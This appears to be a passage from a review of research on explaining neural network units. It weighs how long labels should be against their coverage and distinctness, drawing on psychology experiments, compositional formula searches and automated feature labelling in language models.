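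The preference can also distort what people remember. In another experiment, 108 students saw pictures of aliens testing positive or negative for each disease, chose a diagnosis, and then estimated how common the diseases were. About 7% of the aliens had the single disease that caused both symptoms. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, students who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, compared with 8% among those who chose the pair.

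People often prefer everyday explanations that name more causes. *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?* (Lim, 2018) contrasts evidence of this preference with Lombrozo's opposite results. In one experiment, 235 Americans each rated one of 24 answers from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. Answers that named more independent causes received higher ratings. Longer answers did too, but length did not predict ratings once the analysis controlled for how well written people thought the answers were.

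A follow-up varied the number of causes directly. Ninety people rated answers to six questions, such as why China's population was still growing despite its one-child policy. Each question had two answers that named different causes, plus a third that joined the two. For all six questions, the joined answer scored higher than the average of its two parts, and 75 of the 90 people gave the joined answers higher ratings overall. Most of the joined answers named more causes than people had said beforehand a good answer should include, but there was no sign that this lowered their ratings.

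The tasks differ in at least two ways. In Lombrozo's scenario a disease always produces its symptoms, so either diagnosis accounts for them completely and a second disease adds nothing to the explanation. In the everyday questions, each further cause makes the outcome seem more inevitable. The students also had to decide which diagnosis was true, whereas people rating an everyday answer could assume the causes it gave were true. One answer about China, for example, cited a falling death rate, although the rate had risen slightly.

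*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested how the arrangement of causes affects 544 adults' preference for simplicity. The preference was strongest when either one or two causes could explain two independent effects, as in the alien diagnosis. It was modest when the choice was between one cause and two that jointly produced a single effect, and in a third arrangement people preferred the more complex explanation. In *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) argue that simple explanations are generally more probable before anyone looks at the data, but often account for the data less well. Lim proposes that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the thing it explains.

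These experiments concern the causes of events, so they apply to labels for units only by analogy. Someone using a polysemantic unit's activations to decide what it responds to is in a similar position to the students, and may settle too quickly on a single theme. Someone rating a finished label is closer to the forum readers, and may reward a longer label without checking whether every part of it is true. Ratings of how good a label seems are therefore weak evidence of its coverage or distinctness.

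### Saying more than the listener needs

If people wanted descriptions to be as short as possible, they would stop adding words once a description picked out the right thing. Following Grice's advice to speakers, as software for generating descriptions tries to do, would have the same result. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) splits this advice into two maxims of quantity, one against saying too little and one against saying too much. For example, a person who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

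Grice had doubts about the second maxim, because saying too much might only waste time and a separate maxim about relevance might already rule it out. But he also saw that additional information could mislead hearers, who may assume it has some point and look for one that isn't there.

Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006), in *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?*, tested whether speakers follow the second maxim. Ten students looked at photographs of objects being moved and told a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, how to make the same moves. One photograph might show an apple on a towel, and the next the same apple in a box. If there is only one apple, "put the apple in the box" is enough, but speakers added unnecessary detail, as in "put the apple on the towel in the box", almost a third of the time. The paper also cites similar results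 from 1982, when adults hardly ever gave an ambiguous description but included unnecessary words in more than a quarter of trials.

Listeners rated the instructions with additional words no worse than concise ones, but their eye movements suggested some confusion. The wording may have caused this confusion more than the length did. In "put the apple on the towel in the box", the towel at first sounds like the destination. In an earlier experiment with one apple, listeners who heard a sentence of this kind looked at an empty towel on 55% of trials. They almost never did when they heard "the apple that's on the towel", which is longer but unambiguous.

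Researchers still disagree about how little people care about excess detail. Davies and Katsos (2013), in *Are speakers and listeners 'only moderately Gricean'?*, found that speakers and listeners are sensitive to too much information as well as too little, and attributed the earlier result to features of the situation. Engelhardt's team replied in *Are listeners 'fully' Gricean?* that they had never claimed people were completely insensitive to either. Neither side's evidence suggests that speakers look for the shortest description that works. Speakers seem to avoid ambiguity first and consider length second, so they give up conciseness more readily than distinctness.

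Unnecessary words in a unit's label can mislead readers in the way Grice described. Suppose a unit responds to dogs of any size, but every dog in the test set is large. "Dog" and "large dog" then have the same coverage and distinctness. Someone who reads "large dog" will probably assume that "large" is there for a reason and that the unit doesn't respond to small dogs. Engelhardt and colleagues make the same point about "the large apple", which leads a listener to expect a smaller one nearby. The measured scores don't reveal the mistake about dogs, because the test set includes no small ones.

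### Rules that people have to apply

Researchers can test an explanation of a model by checking whether readers predict the model correctly, a test that everyday descriptions usually lack. Lakkaraju and colleagues ran such a test to compare their rule sets, in which each rule applies independently, with an ordered list, in which a rule applies only if none of the rules above it did. People given the independent rules answered multiple-choice questions about the classes, and wrote descriptions of them, faster and more accurately than people given the ordered list.

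An ordered list of rules can be short and still take a lot of work to understand. To find out which inputs the sixth rule covers, the reader has to combine its conditions with the negations of the five rules above it. In Feldman's terms, the formula for those inputs is much longer than the rule as written. Counts of rules or words are therefore useful for comparing the conciseness of explanations only when readers have to process those explanations in the same way.

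People's answers to questions about rules show whether they can use the rules, but not what they come to believe about the system. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) studied those beliefs in a small experiment with a music recommender. It varied the explanations' soundness, which is how truthful they were about the system, and their completeness, which is how much of the system they described. Completeness is close to coverage. Soundness resembles distinctness because both fall when an explanation includes something that doesn't belong, but soundness applies to statements about how a system works rather than to the inputs that fit a label.

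Completeness mattered more than soundness for people's understanding. Some kinds of additional information helped participants understand the recommender more accurately and made reading the explanations feel more worth the effort. Participants found heavily oversimplified explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. Simplifying an explanation can therefore make it harder to use if it no longer matches what the system does. With so few participants, the finding that completeness matters more than soundness is tentative, and a music recommender's explanations are far richer than the label on a single unit.

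### How many concepts people can check

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence on length in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They studied explanations that account for an image classifier's decision by adding up points for the concepts in a picture. In their example, a bed adds 4.2 points to the score for "bedroom", a coffee table subtracts 1.5, and the full explanation includes 37 concepts. Many existing methods start from much larger vocabularies of 112, 660 or 1,197 concepts.

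The 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each saw ten pictures. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which of those concepts appeared in each picture. A computer used their answers to calculate scores for four classes, and participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

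| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts present that people recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the accuracy column is based on the class that scored highest according to the participants' own markings. Random guessing among the four classes would be right 25% of the time.

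People took longer over long explanations but spent less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. They also missed more of the concepts that were there, over two in five with 32 concepts. The example pictures took the least time and led to almost the same accuracy as the lists. Individual accuracy varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, so the small differences in accuracy between groups mean little.

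Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the explanation gives the model's answer if every concept is marked correctly. Someone who recognised all the concepts would therefore have scored 100% with any of the three lists, so the shortfall of about 35 percentage points is due entirely to errors in recognising concepts. But this choice of pictures also removed the main advantage of a longer list, its ability to account for more of the model's decisions. The experiment therefore shows how much harder a longer list is to use, but not whether 32 concepts give a better overall picture of the model than 8.

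In the second part of the study, which examined that trade-off, participants chose whether they preferred an explanation with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. A chart showed them the percentage of the model's predictions that each explanation accounted for.

| Concepts | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who preferred this length | 12% | 28% | 33% | 21% | 6% |

Some participants chose whichever explanation was most correct. Others considered diminishing returns, including one who preferred 16 concepts because adding more improved correctness only a little. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts, but their data don't show a sudden change at 32. The middle preference was 16, and recognition had already fallen by more than ten percentage points between 8 concepts and 16. A limit of 32 is better understood as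 the most a typical participant would tolerate than as a length people handle well.

The participants who expressed these preferences had little experience of machine learning. They rated it at 2.5 out of 5 on average, between having heard of it and knowing the basics. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults in a model would accept longer explanations if they were more correct. They don't expect expertise to greatly affect how well people spot a sofa or a lamp in a picture. If so, experts may ask for longer explanations than they can apply reliably by eye, and would do better to let software check the concepts.

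Even a list short enough to apply without mistakes can misrepresent the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two different sets of labelled pictures. The explanation for the class "hockey arena" was grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one set, and plaything and road with the other. They also used Network Dissection, the method of Bau, Zhou and colleagues, to label 123 of the classifier's units with each set, and 60 units received very different labels. One unit was labelled "pool table" with one set and "horse" with the other. Both labels are short and easy to apply, but the difference between them came from the pictures, because the unit was the same.

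## How much does an explanation of a network gain when it is allowed to grow?

Many participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study would accept a longer explanation if it accounted for more of the model's predictions. For single units in image networks, most of the gain comes from the first few terms, and even ten-term formulas match a unit's activity poorly. For whole classes, a few short explanations can account for nearly every picture. In both cases, the effect of extra length depends on whether the new terms add alternatives or conditions.

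### From one label to a formula

Network Dissection, the method of Zhou and colleagues, gives each unit a single label. It needs a set of pictures in which people have marked the regions that show each labelled concept. The method

1. runs the network on every picture and stretches the unit's grid of activations to the size of the picture,
2. marks the pixels where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5%,
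3. compares the marked pixels with the regions that carry each label, and
4. gives the unit the label with the highest IoU, the score that counts both misses and false alarms.

A computer can easily try a thousand labels one by one. Mu and Andreas kept the same score but let an explanation combine labels with AND, OR and NOT, which produces far too many formulas to try. They therefore used beam search, which extends only the most promising formulas:

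1. Score every single label and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every label in the vocabulary, using each connective. With 1,105 labels and a choice of AND, OR and AND NOT, this gives about 33,000 new formulas.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat the second and third steps up to the maximum length, then return the formula with the highest IoU.

For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, the average intersection over union (IoU) was 0.059 when explanations had one label and 0.099 when they had up to ten, an increase of 68%. Beyond ten labels, the gains were smaller.

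An IoU of 0.099 is still low. A formula with that score and equal coverage and distinctness scores about 0.18 on each, so it misses about four-fifths of the pixels that activate the unit, and about four-fifths of the pixels it picks out don't activate it. This is partly because the threshold is strict. Only 0.5% of all pixels activate the unit, so a formula that applies to 2% of pixels can't have a distinctness above 0.25. Scene labels make this worse because they apply to every pixel in a picture. Mu and Andreas also mention noisy activations, mistakes by the unit and concepts that the vocabulary lacks.

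The longer formulas were more useful for judging what kind of unit each one described. Mu and Andreas used the ten-term formulas when they inspected 128 units and judged 31% of them polysemantic. The other 88 units responded to a meaningful combination of things:

- 50 had formulas whose words belonged together, such as parts of a bathroom,
- 28 responded to something recognisable for which the vocabulary had no word, like vertical rails, and
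- 10 responded to a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

A reader who sees a list of bathroom fixtures can replace it with the word "bathrooms". For units like these, the long formula helps the reader find a short explanation that the method could not have found by itself. IoU doesn't measure this benefit, since a list of ten related things can score the same as a list of ten unrelated ones.

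### What each added term buys

One of the scene network's units shows how the gain shrinks as the formula grows. The single label "bullring" has an IoU of 0.05 for this unit. The best formula of up to three terms has an IoU of 0.12, and the best of up to ten has 0.17. On average, the second and third terms add 0.035 each, and the next seven add about 0.007 each. The ten-term formula joins eight kinds of sports ground with OR, including volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, and then excludes football fields and railings.

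An OR term can only add pixels to those the formula already picks out, so it never lowers coverage. For example, "tennis court" adds active pixels that "bullring" misses. An AND or AND NOT term can only remove pixels, so it can't raise coverage and improves IoU only if it makes the formula more distinct. "NOT football field", for example, removes pixels that don't activate the unit.

Simple arithmetic shows when a term is worth adding. Since hits and misses together make up all the active pixels,

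IoU = hits / (active pixels + false alarms)

Suppose 600 pixels activate a unit and a formula picks out 50 of them along with 400 others. Its IoU is 50 / 1,000 = 0.05. An OR term that adds 6 hits and 100 false alarms raises the score to 56 / 1,100, or 0.051, although 94% of the pixels it adds are wrong. An OR term improves IoU whenever the ratio of new hits to new false alarms exceeds the current IoU. An exclusion improves IoU when the ratio of hits removed to false alarms removed is below the current IoU, so one that removes 100 false alarms from the original formula must remove fewer than 5 hits.

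When a formula fits badly, then, it is easy to improve its score with another loosely related alternative and hard to improve it with an exclusion. This fits an observation in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that OR connects most of the labels in the formulas that beam search finds. The same study warns that greater length can inflate IoU artificially, and it reports coverage and distinctness separately for units in a scene network:

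| Explanation | Coverage | Distinctness | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| one label | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| formula of up to three terms | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

IoU rose by more than half, but average coverage and distinctness barely changed. A single label with a coverage of 0.14 and a distinctness of 0.15 would have an IoU of 0.08, well above the average of 0.05. Many of the single labels must therefore have had much higher coverage than distinctness, or the reverse. With three terms, the standard deviation across units fell from 0.17 to 0.10 for coverage and from 0.15 to 0.10 for distinctness. The extra terms seem to have helped mainly by balancing the two kinds of error.

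A small gain in IoU can still be useful. One of the units that contributed most to the class "swimming hole" had the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The "NOT blue" term suggested an experiment that "water" alone would not have. Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, and the network's answer changed to "grotto". Of three other networks trained on the same scenes, some made the same mistake.

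For some purposes a short formula is better even though it fits less well. Mu and Andreas also studied a language network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. IoU was still rising at 30 terms. But the better a formula described a unit, the less accurate the network tended to be when that unit was active (a correlation of −0.60 with formulas of up to three terms), and this relationship was clearest for short formulas. If a few words describe a unit in this network well, the unit is probably relying on a crude shortcut. For example, the first term in one unit's formula was the presence of "nobody" in the second sentence. Given "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", the network correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking",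 the network wrongly found a contradiction. The first term was enough to predict this error, without the three exclusions that followed it.

The relationship was reversed in the scene network, which was more accurate on pictures that activated well-described units. The correlation grew as formulas became longer, and was 0.31 when they had ten terms.

### Why researchers stop at three terms

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, estimate the highest IoU that a formula could reach by adding more terms. They point out that without a limit on length, this maximum would converge to 1, a perfect match, for any starting formula, so it would not help in choosing between formulas.

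Their estimate assumes the best case, in which new terms keep adding hits without adding false alarms. Real formulas can do much worse. Two pixels with the same labels satisfy the same formulas, so if only one activates the unit, no formula can tell them apart. In Mu and Andreas's scene network, the average was levelling off near 0.1, which suggests that length was no longer the main obstacle by then. With a vocabulary rich enough to distinguish every input, a formula could approach a perfect match by listing each input that activates the unit.

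Most work of this kind limits formulas to three terms. La Rosa and Gilpin justify the limit by saying that long explanations would not help users understand the unit. The limit also makes an exact search possible. With 1,198 labels and three connectives, there are about 15 billion ways to build a formula of up to three terms, and allowing a fourth would multiply that number by about 3,600.

The three-term limit is less necessary for approximate searches. La Rosa and Gilpin's improved beam search took about 11 seconds per unit to find three-term formulas on a dataset with 847 labels, and about 25 seconds to find 20-term ones. The case for three terms therefore rests mostly on what readers can use, and these researchers adopted the number itself as a convention from earlier studies. It is well below the 16 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants most often preferred. However, those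 participants only had to tick concepts on a list, while someone reading a formula also has to work out how its terms combine.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) explains that the limit excludes concepts that match the unit's activity less well than those already in the formula, as well as concepts that may match it well but add too little to what the formula already covers. Suppose a unit responds to the wings of cardinals and blue jays. Once the formula includes both species, adding "wing" with OR contributes few new hits, so the formula may instead include a weaker concept that covers something different. Readers therefore can't conclude from the absence of "wing" that the unit doesn't respond to wings.

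La Rosa and Gilpin recovered some of the missing concepts by running the search several times with different vocabularies. They explained one unit of a bird-species network with a mixed vocabulary, then with only species, shapes and colours, and then with only body parts. The mixed vocabulary gave the highest IoU, but the separate runs showed that the unit responded to particular species and colours of bird and to specific parts of those birds. Three short formulas are longer in total than one, but they are probably easier to follow than a single formula of nine terms because each is the answer to a separate question.

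### Better formulas of the same length

If formulas are limited to three terms, a better search might still find a better one. Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards low-scoring ones early. La Rosa and Gilpin's exact method instead calculates upper and lower bounds on the IoU that each unfinished formula could reach. It works on the most promising formulas first and discards any whose upper bound is below a score that another formula is certain to reach. The formula it returns is therefore guaranteed to have the highest IoU of all those allowed.

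For a scene network and a vocabulary of 1,198 overlapping labels, the exact method estimated scores for about 128 million candidates per unit but had to calculate the true IoU of only 47 on average. It took 96 minutes per unit, about as long as ordinary beam search. The improved beam search took about two minutes to find the same formulas as the ordinary one.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the exact results with those of beam search in three networks. The last two columns cover only units where the two methods gave different formulas.

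| Network | Units with a non-optimal beam-search formula | IoU, beam search | IoU, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The exact search improved the affected units' scores by only 0.002 to 0.004 on average, far less than the 0.03 gained by allowing three terms instead of one. Beam search is therefore not the main reason that formulas fit badly. DenseNet-161 needed the most corrections, but its affected units score only about 0.04 on average, and La Rosa and Gilpin regard a unit as uninterpretable if its best formula scores below that.

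The wording can change much more than the score. For one ResNet-18 unit, beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.045. The best formula was "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 0.051. Beam search probably missed it because "table OR chair" applies to furniture in every kind of room, so it scores too low and is dropped before the search can add "dining room". The first formula suggests that the unit responds to lamps anywhere, while the second covers only tables and chairs in dining rooms.

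Two formulas can also have the same score but suggest different things about what a unit detects. Beam search described another unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no pictures of ball pits in dining rooms, so this is untested. The exact method returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". This formula has the same length and IoU but applies the exclusion only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms in the dataset.

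Changing the vocabulary can matter more than improving the search. Mu and Andreas could use only concepts that people had already marked in the pictures. La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method lets the user type in any list of concepts, and a segmentation model then marks the regions by assigning a concept to each pixel. For example, one unit seemed to respond to shop windows, but the vocabulary had no term for them, so the search returned "trade name" and similar labels. After the researchers added the missing concepts, the explanation included some of them and IoU rose, even though the limit was still three terms.

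They tested the method on a network that identifies bird species, for which they had no suitable human-made regions. The alternatives were to borrow a dataset of labelled scenes or use a segmentation model with a fixed set of everyday concepts. The table gives the scores for the units' highest activations. It also gives ratings from 100 people, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all), of how many concepts in an explanation appeared in the activating pictures ("present") and how many were useful for telling bird species apart ("relevant").

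| Source of the concepts | Coverage | Distinctness | IoU | Present | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| labelled scenes | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.17 | 1.51 |
| fixed vocabulary | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3.83 | 2.59 |
| open vocabulary | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 3.32 | 4.30 |

All the formulas had at most three terms, but the fixed vocabulary led to labels like "bird" and "animal", which apply to almost everything in a set of bird pictures. Coverage was therefore high and distinctness very low. People gave these explanations the highest rating for presence, because a label like "bird" is clearly correct for a picture of a sparrow. This is another reason to be cautious about asking people only whether a label fits the pictures that activate a unit.

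The large difference in relevance is not very surprising, because La Rosa and Gilpin built the open vocabulary for this task and refined it as they went, whereas the labelled scenes included things like pool tables, and participants judged those explanations on a different set of pictures. The result shows the value of choosing a vocabulary to suit the network, but it doesn't show that model-made regions are better than human-made ones. On scenes where both were available, the two kinds of region gave similar scores, although they agreed on only 56% of labels for the highest activations. Some of the disagreements were between near-synonyms such as "CD player" and "video player".

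### A formula for each level of activation

An explanation can also grow by covering activations below the usual threshold. The clustered method of La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco divides each unit's non-zero activations into five levels and finds a formula of up to three terms for each level, so a full description can have up to 15 terms. The average IoU over the five levels was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for a single formula describing only the top 0.5% of activations.

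The results for the separate levels show that most of that improvement is illusory. The last column gives the share of units whose formula the method also produces for an untrained network.

| Level of activation | Coverage | Distinctness | IoU | Same as untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0% |
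| 5 (highest) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0% |

The formulas with the highest scores are the least informative. At the lowest level they are typically lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", which apply to so much of every picture that they overlap with almost any pattern of activity. An untrained network is a useful check on any explanation with high coverage, because a formula that fits untrained units equally well can't describe something that a trained unit has learned.

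The formulas for the middle levels are more informative. One unit's formulas described streets in increasingly specific settings as activation rose. Another's described unrelated things at different levels, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. When the researchers inspected 128 units across all five levels, they judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts, whereas Mu and Andreas had found 31% looking only at the highest activations. These judgements are subjective, as the researchers acknowledge, and some of the increase may come from the uninformative formulas at the lower levels. Still, the results suggest that a short label for a unit's strongest activations often leaves out unrelated things that activate it more weakly.

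### Lists of concepts for a whole class

When an explanation lists the concepts behind a network's decisions, researchers need a different measure of how much it accounts for. Completeness is the share of the network's accuracy, above chance, that somebody could recover from the listed concepts alone. Yeh and colleagues define it as

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance accuracy) / (network's accuracy − chance accuracy)

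To measure completeness, researchers train a predictor that receives only the strength of each listed concept. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so chance accuracy is 10%. If the network is right 90% of the time and the predictor 70%, completeness is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

Coverage measures whether an explanation applies to a concept's members, while completeness measures whether the listed concepts carry the information that the network uses. If a network tells aeroplanes from birds in pictures that all show the sky, "sky" applies to every aeroplane, so it has a coverage of 1 as a description of that class. Its completeness is 0 because knowing that a picture shows the sky doesn't help anyone guess the class. Completeness is also a property of the whole list, since some concepts are informative only in combination with others.

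Making each concept bigger can shorten a list of concepts without making it less complete. Most methods represent a concept by a single direction in the network's activations. Multi-dimensional concept discovery, which Johanna Vielhaben, Stefan Blücher and Nils Strodthoff introduced in 2023, gives each concept several directions, so that one concept can record which variety of something is present as well as how strongly. Counting concepts overstates the saving, however, because a concept with ten directions can hold as much information as ten concepts with one direction each. Labels from a larger vocabulary also shorten a list partly by putting more information into each item.

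### Which concepts are enough to produce a decision

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for the smallest sets of concepts that affect a network's decision about a picture. Their method alters the network's activations to erase a concept, while trying to leave the other concepts as they were. They define two kinds of explanation:

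- An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to preserve the decision when all the others are erased.
- A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the decision when all the others are kept.

Both kinds of explanation must be minimal, meaning no smaller part of the set has the same effect. For a correctly classified image of a ship, the concept "harbour" alone might be an abductive explanation.

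With vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, one of the search methods found an average of about 550 abductive explanations for each picture that a network correctly recognised as a car. Canizales and colleagues therefore looked for explanations that many pictures share. They took sets of pictures on which a network behaved the same way, such as cars it recognised correctly or trucks it failed to recognise, and calculated each explanation's coverage of the set.

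For all four behaviours reported in detail, five or fewer explanations together covered every picture, at least with the most successful of the three ways of erasing concepts. The explanations also seem fairly distinct. When the researchers mixed in pictures that showed other behaviours, the share of pictures that each explanation covered fell considerably, which would not have happened if the explanations applied equally well to everything.

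Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more pictures than those with three or more, so Canizales and colleagues conclude that there is no need to search for larger explanations. This is good advice for someone who wants a quick overview, but the comparison favours short explanations in two ways.

The requirement that explanations be minimal matters more. Suppose "harbour" is enough to preserve the decision for 80 of 100 pictures of ships. "Harbour and mast" can then count as an explanation for at most the other 20, because for the first 80 it isn't minimal. Yet keeping both concepts should preserve the decision for at least 80 pictures, because the method assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original decision. The low coverage of long explanations therefore partly reflects how the researchers count them.

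The search also examined short explanations more thoroughly than long ones, because the only exhaustive method stopped at two concepts and the method that could find longer ones stopped after 250 rounds. Testing the explanations found for one picture on the others reduced this bias.

High coverage didn't guarantee a sensible explanation, either. For one network's correct classifications of ships, one of the five explanations with the highest coverage combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". This four-concept explanation is also an exception to the rule that long explanations cover little. For the same network's correct classifications of farmland in satellite pictures, "fairy" and "coal" were each among the top five. Such explanations may show that a network relies on irrelevant features, or they may come from errors in how the method represents or erases concepts.

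### Alternatives and conditions

Mu and Andreas's formulas fitted better as they grew, whereas Canizales and colleagues' explanations covered fewer pictures as they grew. The two results are compatible because the added terms usually do different things. Suppose that 60 of 100 pictures of ships show a harbour, 50 show open sea and 30 show both:

| Description | Terms | Pictures covered |
|---|---|---|
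| harbour | 1 | 60 |
| harbour OR open sea | 2 | 80 |
| harbour AND open sea | 2 | 30 |

Most of the terms in Mu and Andreas's formulas are alternatives, like the kinds of sports ground, so adding them widens coverage. In Canizales and colleagues' work, a picture has to match every concept in an explanation, so adding concepts narrows the explanation's coverage. But their separate explanations are alternatives to one another, so five together can cover every picture even though most of them cover few on their own.

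If Goodwin and Johnson-Laird are right about the burden of separate cases, the kind of growth that widens coverage probably also makes more work for the reader. Five explanations of one concept each may therefore be harder to remember than one explanation of five concepts, though both include five concepts.

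## Why do descriptions built from the strongest examples miss members?

Mu and Andreas's search scored each formula against the whole test set. Most labels for language model features come from a method that takes less work, in which a second language model reads a few of the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes one short description of them. This description often leaves out members that activate the feature less strongly, because the strongest examples are a small and unusually uniform share of the members.

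### The usual labelling pipeline

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method with GPT-2 XL, an early language model from the company OpenAI. It has three steps:

1. Run the network on tens of thousands of short texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these texts to a stronger model, GPT-4, along with the activation of each token, and ask for a short explanation.
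3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test texts. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Bau Lab's page *Automated Interpretability* reports that strongly activating texts were more informative to GPT-4 than random ones. OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. The average score was only 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), though more than 1,000 neurons reached 0.8. Even a score of 0.8 means only that the label accounts for most of a neuron's behaviour on the texts that activate it most strongly.

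This design favours short labels over complete ones, because the model that writes the label never sees most of the members and is usually told to be brief. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar pipeline for SAE features. The prompt calls for a "short and concise" answer, forbids lists of possible interpretations, and allows the model to ignore uninformative examples. But a list may be the only accurate description of a unit that responds to both cats and car bonnets.

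Paulo's research group, EleutherAI, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. If the 20 strongest texts all happen to contain "don't stop", nothing in them shows that the feature is also active on "stop" in "won't stop".

### Why the strongest examples look alike

A small difference in average activation can keep a whole group of members out of the strongest examples. Suppose a unit has 10,000 members, half about cats and half about car bonnets. Activations in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 5 for cats and 4 for bonnets. A random bonnet activates the unit more than a random cat about a quarter of the time. But on average more than 19 of the 20 strongest members are cats, and about half the time all 20 are. When all 20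 are cats, the label "cats" fits every example the explainer was given, but its coverage is only 0.5.

Descriptions built from the strongest examples also miss members when a concept varies by degree. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a unit that responds to roundness and a set of shapes that change gradually from squares into circles. The unit is active on all the rounded shapes but most active on circles, so the strongest images are all circles. Someone who sees only those images will conclude that the unit responds to circles, and won't expect it to respond to a square with rounded corners. Splitting roundness into several narrower concepts would mean deciding where to divide the shapes and how many concepts a reader can manage.

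Kondapaneni and colleagues also found a real case in a small network trained to recognise handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. They compared an early version of the network, which was 94% accurate, with a later one that was 98% accurate. Each version had a direction that was most active on 5s and less active on 3s and 8s. The strongest examples were 5s in both, so the two explanations looked the same, even though the later version's direction was relatively less active on 3s and 8s.

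### The same neuron in different datasets

The strongest examples also depend on which texts the researcher uses. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, a language model from Google. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated one neuron were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were sentences that began with a date. In novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket or a bag. Each pattern is clear, but a label based on any one of them would miss the other two.

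To see how common this was, annotators looked at sentences in groups of ten, without knowing how the researchers had chosen each group.

| Source of the ten sentences | Groups | Groups in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| strongest for a neuron | 25 | 20 |
| strongest for a random direction | 33 | 27 |
| random | 29 | 4 |

Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. More troubling, the strongest examples for random directions also showed clear patterns, even though a direction chosen at random is unlikely to represent any one concept. A clear pattern among a unit's strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents that pattern.

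Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect largely to how the model arranges sentences. It gives similar activations to sentences on similar subjects, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the model's activations, so each has its own cluster of sentences at the far end. Some of the similarity among a unit's strongest examples therefore comes from this arrangement rather than from the unit itself.

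Some words became steadily more common in all four datasets as a neuron's activation rose, so the neurons were not meaningless, but this trend is hard to spot in ten sentences. The datasets also differ in how strongly they activate a neuron. The ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two datasets, so some of the changes in meaning may come from differences between strong and weaker activations.

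### How many members do the labels miss?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured both kinds of error in the GPT-2 XL labels. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and write a sentence around each one, then checked whether the neuron was active. To look for misses, they searched a large collection of texts for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label applied to them.

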